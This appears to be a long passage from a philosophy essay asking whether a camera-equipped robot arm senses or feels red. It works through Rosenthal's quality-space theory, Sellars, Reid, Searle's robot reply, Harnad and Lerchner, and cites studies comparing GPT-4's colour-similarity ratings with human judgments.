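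By 2026 robot controllers had moved in this direction. In a post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière single out "vision-language-action" models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence. These models take in camera images, an instruction in words and the positions of the robot's joints, and output movements. Training links these inputs to the movements, so it keeps at least some internal states because they help the robot bring about a certain result.

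Much depends on how the model was trained. Most often it learns by imitation, reproducing a human operator's movements. A state that tracks the cup then persists because it helps predict what the operator's hand will do next, whether or not the robot ever lifts a cup. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that prediction can be enough, since a network trained only to predict moves in a board game can develop states that track the board. Training on the robot's own results would make a stronger case, and in late 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that it had trained a later π model on the model's own successes and failures as well as on demonstrations. If an internal state survives such training because it tracked where the cup was, it has its function for much the same reason as the state in the child's head.

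In a comment under Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak objects that this proves too much. Engineers also tune the simple feedback controllers in ovens until they work, and in both cases a human decides what counts as success. The point about human judges is less convincing, because the child who learned "bird" had human judges too, and nobody concludes that the child's concept belongs to the parents. The oven comparison is stronger, because if a controller tunes itself by trial and error, its internal states may well have acquired the function of tracking temperature. A follower of Dretske can accept that and still deny that the oven senses heat, because its states serve no conceptual system. Coelho Mollo and Millière also say that a system can have states with content without having a mind or being conscious.

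Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects to the whole approach. He argues that causal relations and selection histories are further descriptions of how a representation might relate to a thing, and that a description does not connect directly to the thing. But a description of digestion can be correct without digesting anything. Likewise, the theory only has to state the conditions that the robot must meet.

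Relying on history also means, more strangely, that two arms with identical connections can differ in whether their states are about anything. Suppose a fault in a memory chip happened to produce exactly the connection strengths that another arm had acquired in months of training. The two arms would handle cups identically, so Putnam would have to say that both sense the cup or neither does. On the historical view, the trained arm's states are about cups, while the accidental arm's are about nothing. Dretske considered the equivalent case of a human duplicate formed by chance, and in 1995 he accepted that it would have no experiences. Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject the historical view.

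Even for the trained arm, it is not obvious which function its states have acquired. Dretske asks why a child who has learned "water" hasn't learned "contains oxygen", since every sample of water contained oxygen. He answers that we can test the child with rust or air, which also contain oxygen, and the child doesn't respond. Engineers can test the arm in the same way with a steel cup, a red ball and a photograph of a cup. The results may not match any human word. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that trained networks could have partly or wholly alien contents, which depend on what mattered in training. An arm trained only on mugs might have a state for loops that a finger fits through, and none for cups.

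## The view that sensory qualities can exist unfelt

Papineau separates representing red from feeling anything. David Rosenthal, a philosopher at the City University of New York, thinks that even the sensory quality itself, the red of a sensation of red, can belong to a state that nobody is aware of being in. In *Qualities and Consciousness* (Rosenthal, 2023), he calls such qualities "mental qualities" and argues that awareness of them is something extra that usually, but not always, accompanies them in people.

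Rosenthal admits that most philosophers reject this view. Even Freud, who thought the mental was in itself unconscious, denied that there could be unconscious feelings. One reason for the common view is that people seem to learn about sensory qualities only by having them. Rosenthal replies that we often know what other people are feeling, as when we see that someone is in pain. He also thinks that if we could learn what red is only by being aware of it, and could not learn its causes and effects that way, nobody could say anything informative about it.

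For evidence he turns to an experiment by Diana Raffman. She showed people pairs of colour patches that were either identical or differed by too little to notice. When someone judged two patches to be the same, a disc appeared, and the person adjusted its colour to match them. As the wavelengths of the patches rose, the settings of the disc rose more or less in step, even across pairs that people had called identical. Rosenthal concludes that the participants' sensations differed in quality in ways they weren't aware of. (He also relies on blindsight and on stimuli hidden by a mask.)

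An opponent can say that processing in the visual system guided the settings without any sensory quality. Rosenthal answers that if processing alone could do this, it could also be enough when people discriminate colours consciously, and the qualities they are aware of would then have no effect.

### What makes a quality conscious

If quality and awareness are separate, each needs its own theory. Quality-space theory is about which quality a state has, and higher-order thought theory is about when the state is conscious.

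The second theory starts from the idea that a state is not conscious if the person is wholly unaware of being in it. Rosenthal infers that a state is conscious when the person has a suitable awareness of being in it, and he thinks this awareness is a thought, roughly "I am seeing red". The thought must not seem to the person to rest on an inference. If someone works out from a friend's remarks that they must be angry, that thought does not make their anger conscious. The thought need not itself be conscious. It is conscious only if the person has a second thought about it, which Rosenthal thinks is rare.

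Karen Neander and Joseph Levine asked what happens when a state has the quality red but the person's thought is of seeing green. Levine argued that whichever colour the person seems to see, either the quality or the thought has no role. Rosenthal replies that they have different roles. The person would seem to see green and sincerely say so, but the red quality would still affect the person's reactions to other things.

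Rosenthal thinks this has happened in a laboratory. In 1996 John Grimes reported that he had changed pictures while viewers' eyes were jumping from one point to another, when almost no signal from the eye reaches the visual cortex. In one case 18 per cent of viewers missed a prominent change from green to red. These viewers' eyes were now sending signals caused by red, but presumably they still seemed to see green, though they might have begun to see red without noticing a change. Rosenthal, one of the researchers who presented a replication, writes in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities* (2025) that some of its participants reported still seeing the old item.

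### Three colours and the steps between them

Rosenthal works out which quality a state has by starting from what a creature can tell apart. Two stimuli are just noticeably different if the creature can distinguish them but could not if they were physically any more alike. In practice, experimenters count two colours as distinguished if a person tells them apart in some fixed share of trials, sometimes half and sometimes more. A correct guess counts even if the person reports no difference, so the test doesn't require awareness.

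An experimenter could map every colour a person can distinguish by starting from one colour and moving outwards one just noticeable difference at a time. The distance between two colours is then the number of steps between them.

If colour A is 4 steps from colour B, B is 3 steps from colour C, and A is 7 steps from C, then the three fit on a line with B in the middle, because 4 + 3 = 7. Shades of grey from dark to light would behave like this.

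Now suppose that A is only 5 steps from C. On a line, with A 4 steps from B and C 3 steps from B, A and C would have to be either 7 steps apart or 1. To get 5, C has to move off the line. If B is at (0, 0), A at (4, 0) and C at (0, 3), the distance from A to C is

√(4² + 3²) = √25 = 5

These three colours need a plane because there is a shorter route from A to C than the one through B. Four colours that are each 5 steps from all the others need a third dimension, since three of them form a triangle and the fourth must be above or below it. People's colour space has three dimensions: hue, saturation and brightness.

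Nobody maps a whole space like this, because it would take far too long. Researchers usually ask people how similar various colours are, then use multidimensional scaling to find an arrangement of points that fits the answers. This is risky because scaling represents similarity as distance, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites Amos Tversky's argument that people's similarity judgments break the rules any distance must obey. For example, a distance must be the same in both directions, but people may judge a copy to be more like the original than the original is like the copy. Rosenthal treats scaling as a practical shortcut and thinks that just-noticeable differences define a quality.

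A point on the map can also be too exact to represent a quality. Lee (2021), in *Modeling Mental Qualities*, compares seeing something as crimson when looking straight at it with seeing it merely as red from the corner of the eye. The second experience is not of any particular shade, so no single point represents it. Lee proposes using regions instead, with larger regions for less precise qualities. Rosenthal adopts the idea, partly because some physically different stimuli are impossible to tell apart.

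### The colour space of the robot arm

The same test works on the robot arm's camera. Its reading for the red cup averaged 2,048 converter units, from 6,000 electrons, with a typical scatter of 77 electrons. Suppose the robot takes one exposure of each of two surfaces and has to pick the one that reflects more red light. The scatter will sometimes make it pick wrongly. For the robot to be right 75 per cent of the time, a common threshold for a choice between two things, the averages must differ by about 0.95 times the scatter, or about 74 electrons (25 converter units).

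The scatter is the square root of the charge, so the steps get wider as the light gets brighter. Between charges of N₁ and N₂ electrons, the number of just noticeable steps is roughly

2 × (√N₂ − √N₁) / 0.95

From darkness to the top of the scale at 12,000 electrons, this comes to about 230 steps, although the converter has 4,096 units. An orange cup might give the same red and blue readings as the red one but a green reading of 1,024 instead of 410. Those green readings correspond to 3,000 and 1,200 electrons, so the orange cup is about 42 steps from the red one. (This ignores every source of noise except the random arrival of photons.)

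Lee's regions suit the camera well, because its reading of the same cup varies slightly each time. If the light drops to a hundredth of its original level and the software brightens the picture to compensate, the readings scatter ten times as widely around the same average. The robot's view is then something like human peripheral vision.

These figures show what the chip makes possible, but Rosenthal's method tests the whole creature. If the robot's program sorts every surface into "red" or "not red" and discards all other color information, the robot can't tell scarlet from crimson, however good its chip is, and its quality space has only two places. So the quality space, like a functional sensory state, depends on which information the robot uses.

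Quality-space theory implies that the state the cup causes in this robot has a sensory quality, if that state counts as perceptual at all. The robot could then literally sense red without feeling anything. The quality need not be the red of human vision, because the robot's filters can separate some lights that a person's cones cannot, and vice versa.

According to higher-order thought theory, a robot that senses red feels it only if it also has a thought that it is seeing red, and that thought does not seem to the robot to come from inference. A diagnostic program might record "camera: red", but a line in a log is hardly a thought of this kind. If another robot did have one, the theory would imply that it consciously saw red.

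Rosenthal treats sincere reports as the best evidence of awareness in people. For animals that can't report, he proposes looking for changes that the animal misses on one test but registers on another, which would suggest that it perceives both consciously and unconsciously. A robot could pass that test too easily. Its gripper might use the live camera image while its speech program uses one that is ten seconds old. If a red cup had just replaced a green one, the robot would grasp the red cup while reporting a green one.

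### The paint shop's colorimeter

A colorimeter, which shops use to match paint, gives each colour a position in a standard colour space called CIELAB. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) puts the just noticeable difference for people at about 2.3 units in this space. Good colorimeters can detect smaller differences. If telling colours apart were enough for having colour qualities, a good colorimeter would have more of them than a person does.

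A defender of the theory could accept that a colorimeter has sensory qualities, since these would be unfelt and would not make the colorimeter conscious. But "quality" would then mean little more than "reading". Rosenthal writes that people making perceptual decisions work "somewhat like measuring devices", though he means this as praise for their reliability.

The better reply is that mental qualities belong to perceiving, which also involves concepts of what kind of thing is there. The colorimeter has no such concepts. The robot arm, which recognises a cup and picks it up, comes closer to having them. The drawback of this reply is that a place in a quality space is then not enough to make a state sensory, and something like Dretske's conceptual system is also needed.

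The colorimeter is also a problem for the argument from Raffman's patches. It discriminates colours by processing alone, and nobody infers from this that the qualities in human vision do nothing. Rosenthal can answer that people use one visual system for both conscious and unconscious discrimination, so one explanation should cover both. This answer is reasonable for people, but it gives no reason to expect mental qualities in a robot that works differently.

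### Swapped colours

John Locke wondered whether a violet might look to one person as a marigold looks to another, without either being able to find out. Rosenthal's *How to think about mental qualities* (2010) answers the common belief that such an undetectable swap is conceivable by appealing to the shape of the quality space. Suppose quality A is 4 steps from B, B is 3 steps from C, and A is 5 steps from C. Exchanging A and C would put A only 3 steps from B, and discrimination tests would detect the change.

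But suppose A and C are each 4 steps from B and 8 steps from each other. Swapping A and C leaves every distance the same. Rosenthal claims that a creature with a symmetrical space couldn't distinguish the stimuli on one side from those on the other, so the two sides would in effect be one. This seems mistaken, because A and C are 8 steps apart and the creature can easily distinguish them, even though each has the same distances to the rest.

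He is on firmer ground when he says that no known sense has a symmetrical space. Whether this settles the matter for people is disputed, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites research suggesting that some colour inversions are possible. An engineer could build symmetry into a robot. The simplified red and green filters described earlier were mirror images of each other. Two robots with such filters could use opposite internal states for red and green and pass exactly the same tests. (Real cameras are less symmetrical.)

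Rosenthal also describes the quality red as the one that enables a perceiver to pick out red things, which gives him another way to deal with these robots. By that rule, both robots have the same quality when they look at the red cup, whichever internal state carries it. The rule identifies the quality by its connection to red things rather than by the distances alone.

### Could the same distances belong to sounds?

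Three musical notes could also be 4, 3 and 5 steps apart. If a quality consisted only of its distances from other qualities, nothing would make one set of states colours and the other sounds. The robot's camera and pressure pad have similar scales, since a reading of 2,048 has neighbours above and below it on both.

Rosenthal separates the senses by asking whether a chain of just noticeable differences connects two qualities. A series of barely different shades connects red to yellow, but no such series connects red to the sound of a flute. This test sorts qualities into families, but he again needs the stimuli to identify which family is colour. Each place on his map corresponds to something in the world that the creature can discriminate, so the map includes more than the distances between qualities.

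Some philosophers hold that red has a character of its own, and that this character explains why red is closer to orange than to green. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares this idea to mass, which an object has regardless of its surroundings, whereas its weight depends on gravity. Rosenthal thinks qualities are more like weight. In *A Defense of Holistic Representationalism*, Berger defends a version of Rosenthal's view in which the relations among experiences determine both what they represent and what they are like.

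Berger (2021), in *Quality-Space Functionalism about Color*, applies the approach to the colours of objects. On this view, the cup's redness is also defined by its place in a space that reflects what creatures can tell apart by sight. He argues that this fits common sense and experimental findings better than rival views do. If he is right, there may be no further fact about what even the cup's red is like in itself, but that doesn't settle the question about sensations, which matters for the robot.

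### Colour similarities in language models

Language models can help separate the structure of colour from the sensing of it. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) compared people with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Using pairs drawn from 93 colours, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness had rated how different the two colours in each pair looked, on a scale from 0 to 7. The models rated the same pairs but received each colour as a hex code, six characters that specify amounts of red, green and blue. The team ran every pair five times and averaged the ratings.

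The usual comparison is a correlation, which checks whether pairs that people rate as different also get high ratings from the model. It takes for granted that red in one table corresponds to red in the other. Kawakita and colleagues removed the names and asked a program to match the colours by their distances alone. Suppose that people put A, B and C at distances of 4, 3 and 5, and a model has three unnamed colours with the same distances. Only one matching gets all three right. For 93 colours, the program looks for the matching that makes this sum as small as possible:

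Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here Dᵢⱼ is the difference between colours i and j for people, D′ₖₗ is the difference between colours k and l for the model, and Γᵢₖ is how strongly the program pairs i with k. The team then restored the names and counted how many colours the program had matched with themselves.

| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
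|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.53% |
| Distances in RGB (amounts of red, green and blue) | 0.60 | 5.38% |
| Distances in CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.30% |
| Chance | – | 1.08% |

GPT-4's ratings matched 85 of the 93 colours, while RGB distances calculated from the hex codes matched only 5, so the ratings were not simply those distances. The result also bears on Locke's puzzle, because the program could not have distinguished the right matching from its mirror image if the human ratings had been perfectly symmetrical.

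These results are early and cover only one kind of task. Kawakita and colleagues point out that GPT-4 may have learned from images as well as text, and that its ratings don't show whether its internal states have the same structure. A version of GPT-4 that received coloured patches gave a similar result, with a slightly lower matching rate.

Later results have been more mixed. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applied the same method to people's similarity judgments for 1,854 objects and to 27 image-processing networks. The best networks, trained on captioned pictures, matched around 20 per cent of the objects. Networks trained on pictures without labels or captions did no better than chance.

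For colour, captions may matter less. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, tested eleven image networks against a model of human colour categories based on a survey of 2,496 people. After allowing for ordinary colour distance, the two networks trained to fill in missing parts of pictures agreed best with the human categories, with correlations of about 0.46, while no other network scored above 0.28. But they also cite a comparison of sixteen networks by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, in which CLIP, which learns from captions, came closest to human similarity judgments. How much captions matter seems to depend on which aspect of human colour vision researchers measure.

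Loyola and colleagues gave colour descriptions to five text-only language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and compared the distances between the models' internal states with distances in CIELAB. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement for samples of 122 descriptions peaked at 0.20 to 0.26 in early layers and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 in the last. Peak agreement was three to four times as high for descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", as for those without one, such as "dull teal". The models' colour structures agreed better across languages than with CIELAB, so the team concluded that the models learn how people talk about colour more than how people perceive it.

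That conclusion needs some caution, because CIELAB is a poor substitute for human ratings in this kind of comparison. In the test by Kawakita and colleagues, it matched human ratings for only 4 of the 93 colours, so a model could differ a good deal from CIELAB and still resemble people.

A model that has only read about colours can learn their arrangement because people with colour vision wrote the text. People can also learn the arrangement without seeing all the colours. In 1992 Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper reported that colour-blind people ordered colour names much as others do, though they ordered coloured patches differently. Knowing the arrangement didn't enable them to tell apart the colours they confused.

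So a human-like colour structure is not enough for sensing colour, and the colour-blind participants show that it isn't necessary either. They matched typical vision far less well than GPT-4 did, but they were looking at colours. By Rosenthal's method, GPT-4's ratings of hex codes produce a space of character strings. To produce a space of colours, one would have to show GPT-4 lights and find the smallest differences it could register. The robot on the workbench already responds to light from the cup, so it is a better candidate for having an unfelt red quality than GPT-4 with its hex codes, even if GPT-4 is much better at predicting which colours a person will find alike.

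## The view that sensing without feeling is sensing only by analogy

Rosenthal allows for a sensation of red that nobody feels. Many philosophers reply that such a state lacks what the word "sensation" names. They can agree with the engineers about everything the robot arm does with the red cup and still hold that, if the arm feels nothing, the word applies to its states only by analogy.

### The smell of a rose

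In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid distinguished sensation from perception, which people confuse when they talk of smelling a rose. The sensation is a pleasant feeling that exists only while someone has it. In perception, the person thinks of an object outside them and believes at once, without reasoning, that it is there. Reid thought that the sensation is a natural sign, and that the mind passes from it to the rose much as a reader passes from printed letters to their meaning. Someone who presses a hand on a table has a feeling in the hand and immediately believes that the table is hard. The feeling is nothing like the table's hardness, which is how firmly its parts hold together, and most people pay no attention to the feeling.

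In a later book, *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), Reid wrote that the essence of a sensation is to be felt, so a sensation that nobody feels does not exist. This fits much of what people say about pain, but someone may say that a headache lasted all afternoon even though a film took their mind off it for an hour. Reid would have to say either that the headache stopped and came back, or that the person went on feeling it without attending to it.

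If Reid is right about sensations, a robot that feels nothing has none, but it might still perceive. Reid thought that people could have been made so that they perceived outside objects without any sensations, and that even in ordinary sight no particular sensation corresponds to a thing's visible shape. He would not have extended this to robots, because he thought only minds can conceive of things and believe in them. Someone who accepts Reid's distinction but not his view of minds could therefore say the arm literally perceives the cup and has sensations only by analogy.

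### Sellars and the borrowed word "red"

Wilfrid Sellars did not share Reid's assumption that people know what their sensations are like simply by having them. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), he imagined ancestors who could talk only about public things such as cups and the weather. One of them, Jones, notices that three people may all be inclined to say that they see a red cup when the first sees a red cup, the second sees a white cup under a red light, and the third is hallucinating. Jones suggests that all three are in the same kind of inner state, one that red things usually cause. He calls it an impression of red.

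Jones has no words for inner states, so he uses the words for objects as a model. It is as if each person had a small red replica of the cup's surface inside them. He then explains how far the model goes, as physicists do when they compare gas molecules to tiny balls and add that the molecules bounce but have no colour. Impressions are states of a person, and they are not literally red. The pattern of likenesses carries over from the model. An impression of red is more like one of orange than one of green, just as red cups look more like orange cups than green ones. With practice, Jones's friends learn to report their impressions directly, without working them out.

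On Sellars's account, "red" literally describes physical objects such as cups, and people apply it to their own sensations by analogy. A critic who says that a robot senses red "only by analogy" therefore has to explain how the robot differs from a person. Sellars thought that people really do have impressions, just as molecules are real even though physicists first pictured them as balls. Each impression has a quality of its own, which a word like "red" picks out indirectly. To explain the difference in these terms, the critic has to claim that the robot has no such state.

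If an impression were only a pattern of likenesses, the robot would have a good case, since its triplet for red is closer to its triplet for orange than to its triplet for green. Sellars thought an impression must be more than this, and his reason came from the example of a pink ice cube, which he discussed in "Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man" (1962). The cube looks pink all the way through, down to its smallest parts, but physics describes it as a collection of colourless particles. Sellars argued that colourless particles can't add up to an unbroken pink, so the pink must belong to the person's sensation. Since neuroscience also describes the brain as a collection of particles, he expected that science would one day have to add something new to account for sensations. A camera frame would certainly lack this unbroken pink, because it is only a grid of separate numbers.

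The argument is weaker than it looks, because a state can represent an unbroken surface without being unbroken. A printer can print the word "smooth" in separate dots. A functionalist will say that the experience represents the cube as pink throughout, though nothing in the head has to be. Sellars would have answered that this account leaves out the pink itself.

Sellars did think a robot could do a good deal without sensations. "Being and Being Known" (1960), a paper for an audience of Catholic philosophers, discusses Aquinas's idea that a knower takes on the form of what is known. In it Sellars describes a robot that sends out high-frequency radiation and picks up what bounces back. The robot prints sentences on a tape, recording for example that a triangular object is at a certain place and time. It can also scan the tape, draw conclusions and add them, so the tape matches the surroundings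 better over time. Sellars said the robot comes to contain a picture, in a literal sense, of its world. By picturing he meant a factual correspondence, maintained by the robot's own workings, between the items on the tape and the things around the robot.

The arm's stored map of the workbench is a picture in this sense, whether or not an engineer looks at it. This view credits the arm with more than Dretske did in 1985, when he thought that a machine's symbols have meaning only for its users. But the wiring fully explains the arm's response to the tape, without any impression of red. So deVries's complaint against Brandom, that an account based on reliable responses leaves out sentience, also applies to the picturing robot.

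### Searle inside the robot

The American philosopher John Searle thought a robot of this kind would lack understanding too. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, copies the answers the rules prescribe, and passes them back. The people outside think they are dealing with a fluent speaker, but he has understood nothing. Since he could run any program this way, he concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

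Some of Searle's critics answered that the room fails only because it is cut off from the world. If the computer were in a robot with a camera and arms, they argued, its symbols would be connected to things, and the robot could come to understand them. This is known as the robot reply. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Searle's response to it. He first remarked that the reply "tacitly concedes that cognition is not solely a matter of formal symbol manipulation". Anyone who thinks the camera makes the difference no longer claims that the right program is sufficient for understanding.

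Searle then put himself inside the robot. In the cup example, he receives a slip of paper with the numbers 2,048, 410 and 330. The rulebook tells him to send out a slip with another number, which closes a gripper out of his sight. He could do this for years without finding out that there was a cup, or that the first number had anything to do with red. The camera has only brought him more symbols. Windridge and Thill (2018) point out that roboticists often create this situation when they put a computational model into a robot so that its symbols will acquire meaning.

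Searle did not mean any of this to show that machines can't have minds. He thought that brains are machines, and that another machine could have a mind if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

A common objection is that the man is only one component. Nobody expects a single part of a person's brain to see, so perhaps the whole robot sees the cup although the man inside it does not. Searle answered the same objection to the room by saying that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, which would leave no larger system to do the understanding. He could not do the same with the robot, because he can't memorise its camera.

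### What Searle cannot do for the robot

In "Minds, Machines and Searle" (1989), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues that Searle's argument against programs doesn't work against a robot whose ability to see includes turning light into signals. If running a program were enough for understanding, anyone who followed its rules would understand, so Searle's failure to understand Chinese counts against the program. To make the same case against the robot, Searle would have to do everything it does and still fail to see. If he takes slips of paper from the camera, the camera is doing part of the job. If he does that part himself by looking at the cup, he really sees it.

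Harnad also argued that a simulated transducer does not transduce. A computer can model the camera chip down to the last electron, but it will not respond when somebody switches on a lamp, just as a simulated aeroplane never leaves the ground. Adding is different, because a computer that simulates adding gets real sums. (Dretske would have disagreed.)

The robot arm has real transducers, so Searle's argument doesn't rule out that the arm sees the cup, but it doesn't show that the arm does see it. Even a security camera with its cable pulled out turns light into charge. When Searle looks at the cup, he uses a human eye and a human brain, and the argument gives no reason to think that transduction is what makes this seeing.

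Harnad himself came to stress how little such a robot would explain about feeling. In *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining* (Harnad, 2011), he imagines a robot that can do everything a normal person can do, for a whole lifetime. He then imagines a version that also copies everything the brain does internally, including its chemistry. Once scientists understood how this robot worked, they would have a complete explanation of what it did, and the explanation would be the same whether or not the robot felt anything. He makes the point with pain. When a hand is in a fire, something has to detect the injury, pull the hand out and avoid fires in future. A mechanism could do all of this, and Harnad asks what feeling the pain would add. (The robot hand that Qiu and colleagues built already does the first two in a small way.)

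For Harnad, seeing an apple is more than being able to identify one, because seeing it feels like something. He treats "sensing" as a synonym of "feeling" and finds the idea of unfelt feelings incoherent. He therefore disagrees with Rosenthal even about the just noticeable difference. Harnad accepts that such tests measure only what people can tell apart, but he adds that people tell things apart by how they look or sound, and that researchers can do little such testing on someone who is fast asleep. On his view, the camera's ability to distinguish 230 steps between darkness and full scale would not show whether it senses anything. Raffman's colour patches are awkward for his view, however, because her participants adjusted the disc in line with differences they had not noticed.

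Judith Economos, commenting under Harnad's article, denied that all conscious states involve feeling. She wrote that she could wonder idly whether it would rain next Thursday, and know which day she was wondering about, without feeling anything. Harnad asked in reply how she knew, if not by what the thought felt like. Economos seems to have the stronger argument, because it is far from clear that wondering about Thursday feels different from wondering about Wednesday. But her point concerns thoughts, and it would be much stranger to say that a burn hurts without feeling like anything.

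### Lerchner's three stages

Searle objected that the symbols in a robot mean nothing to whatever handles them. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, goes further and argues that the hardware contains no symbols until somebody assigns them. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but notes that his argument does not necessarily reflect the company's position.

He starts by distinguishing two processes. In the first, which he calls discretization, the voltage in a digital circuit settles at one of a few stable levels for purely physical reasons. In the second, which he calls alphabetization, somebody has to decide that one range of voltages will count as "1" and another as "0", so that 2.0 volts and 2.1 volts, for example, are the same symbol. In his view, only an agent that already has experiences, which he calls the mapmaker, can do this.

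Lerchner calls it the "transduction fallacy" to think that sensors and motors can turn a computation into an experience. He divides a robot's work into three stages, which are easy to follow in the arm.

1. The sensors turn a physical quantity into a voltage, and a converter turns the voltage into a number. Light from the cup becomes 6,000 electrons and then 2,048. An engineer has calibrated the converter, for instance by choosing 12,000 electrons as the top of the scale.
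2. The controller works on the number 2,048 and a great many others, mostly by multiplying them together and adding up the results, and produces new numbers. The whole of the robot's program runs at this stage, and it never deals with anything except numbers.
3. The motors turn the new numbers back into physical forces, and the fingers close on the cup.

Lerchner accepts that the sensors connect the robot's symbols to things in the world, so that the symbols can refer to the cup, but he denies that this makes the robot feel anything. He says that a weather model with live data from instruments is still not the atmosphere. He also argues that the meaning of a symbol has no effects of its own. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would switch the same way if the symbol referred to nothing.

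Bishop and Nasuto defend this argument and trace it to Searle. They add the philosopher Ernst Cassirer's distinction between signals and symbols. A signal, such as 5 volts in a circuit, is part of the physical world and has physical effects, while a symbol has meaning. They say the core of a robot handles only signals. That may well be right, but it doesn't fit their other claim, that the core is as sealed off from the physical world as the man in Searle's room. If the core handles only physical signals that started at the cup, it isn't sealed off from the cup.

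To show that symbols depend on a mapmaker, Lerchner describes a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key used to read it, the series is a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of share prices, and nothing in the voltages makes one of these readings the right one.

This is persuasive for a device on a shelf, but less so for one connected to other things. If the device drives a loudspeaker, people in the room will hear the melody forwards, whichever key anyone uses to interpret the device's states. The robot arm is connected at both ends. A pad reading of 1,000 or more stops the fingers from closing, even if someone interprets the number as a share price. The circuit also does some of the grouping that Lerchner assigns to the mapmaker. If a transistor switches on at 1.5 volts, then 2.0 and 2.1 volts have practically the same effect on the rest of the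 circuit. Lerchner would call this discretization and say that there are still no symbols. But then the arm works without symbols, and it is hard to see why their absence should decide whether it feels anything.

Some functionalists have changed their theory to meet objections of this kind. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that a computation matters for consciousness only if it is an intrinsic property of the physical system, regardless of how anyone interprets it. Bishop and Nasuto consider a similar proposal from philosophers such as Gualtiero Piccinini, who treat computation as a real feature of organised mechanisms. They reply that two different machines running the same computation share an abstract type, and that somebody has to decide which machines belong to it. But membership of an abstract type doesn't always depend on somebody's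 decision. Weighing a kilogram is also an abstract type, and two bags of sugar can each weigh a kilogram whether or not anybody classifies them.

### Eyes also turn light into pulses

People have transducers too. When light reaches a rod or cone at the back of the eye, it changes the shape of a pigment molecule, and a chain of chemical reactions then changes the cell's voltage. Other cells combine and compare these changes. The last of these cells send spikes, which are electrical pulses of about a tenth of a volt, along the optic nerve. The spikes are nearly the same size however bright the light is. The light itself never gets to the brain, and a lot of detail is lost on the way because each eye has more than a hundred million rods and cones but only about a million nerve fibres.

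If turning light into pulses cuts a robot off from the cup, it should cut people off as well. But people see and feel, so recoding can't be the problem. (William Lycan makes a broader case for treating robots and people alike.)

Lerchner answers that a spike is a symbol only if somebody treats a range of different physical states as the same token, so the brain doesn't run on a code any more than a river does. In his view, the mapmaker is the whole living organism, not a little reader inside the head who decodes the spikes, and the organism's metabolism divides its surroundings into distinct states. The neuroscientist Romain Brette also has doubts about the brain's supposed code, for his own reasons. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, he argues that it is often misleading to say that neurons encode properties of the world.

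Even if all this is true, it doesn't separate the eye from the camera, because Lerchner thinks the voltages in a chip aren't symbols in themselves either. In both cases light causes electrical pulses, the pulses cause movement, and there are no symbols unless somebody supplies them. Lerchner separates the two cases only by further claiming that certain physical processes in a living body amount to experience and that those in a chip do not. That claim may be true, but the three stages don't support it.

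He also argues that if the robot felt something, its chip would have to be capable of consciousness because of its material alone, whatever program it was running. This doesn't follow. Different programs send different currents through the same chip, and someone could hold that feeling comes with only some patterns of current. Similarly, a person can lose consciousness in deep sleep and regain it on waking while the material of their brain stays the same.

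The three stages don't show that the arm feels nothing, but they do count against concluding that a program on a server has begun to feel merely because an engineer has connected it to a camera and a gripper.

Critics point out that many recent robots pass camera images through a neural network straight to the motors, with no human-readable symbols on the way. Lerchner replies that the processor still works with floating-point numbers, which are symbols from a finite set that engineers defined in advance. Analogue chips would not help either, he says, because anyone who identifies a pattern of charge as a "readout" has alphabetized it. But a robot may not need a readout. An engineer could wire a pressure pad so that squeezing it diverts current away from the motor, and the fingers would then stop when they met the cup, without anyone having to identify a pattern of charge.

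Bishop and Nasuto describe a small mobile robot that Nasuto and colleagues connected to rat neurons grown on a grid of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors, and their activity steered it, so the link between sensing and movement included living tissue that does not use digital symbols. Bishop and Nasuto still see no evidence of understanding or agency in this robot, although it is hard to say what such evidence would look like in a dish of cells. Digital symbols are evidently not the main obstacle for them. They think such machines have no metabolism of their own and therefore no stake in what happens to them.

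### Whether an unfelt state is about the cup

Even if the arm feels nothing, it can still find the cup and lift it, but some philosophers think that its states are not really about the cup. In "The Intentionality of Phenomenology and the Phenomenology of Intentionality" (2002), Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue that felt quality by itself gives a state a kind of content. Suppose a computer feeds a brain in a vat exactly the signals that a person's brain receives from the eyes and hands. When the person looks at a red cup, it seems to both that a red cup is within reach, although the brain in the vat has never been near one. Horgan and Tienson conclude that what the two experiences share must come from how they feel. On their view, a robot without feeling lacks content of this sort, however good its cameras are.

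Uriah Kriegel, who also defends this approach, allows unfelt states to have content in a secondary way. In *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011), he proposes that an unconscious state is about something only because an ideal interpreter would ascribe that content to it. The arm's 2,048 would then be about the cup through its relation to a conscious interpreter, much as a diet is healthy because of what it does for the body.

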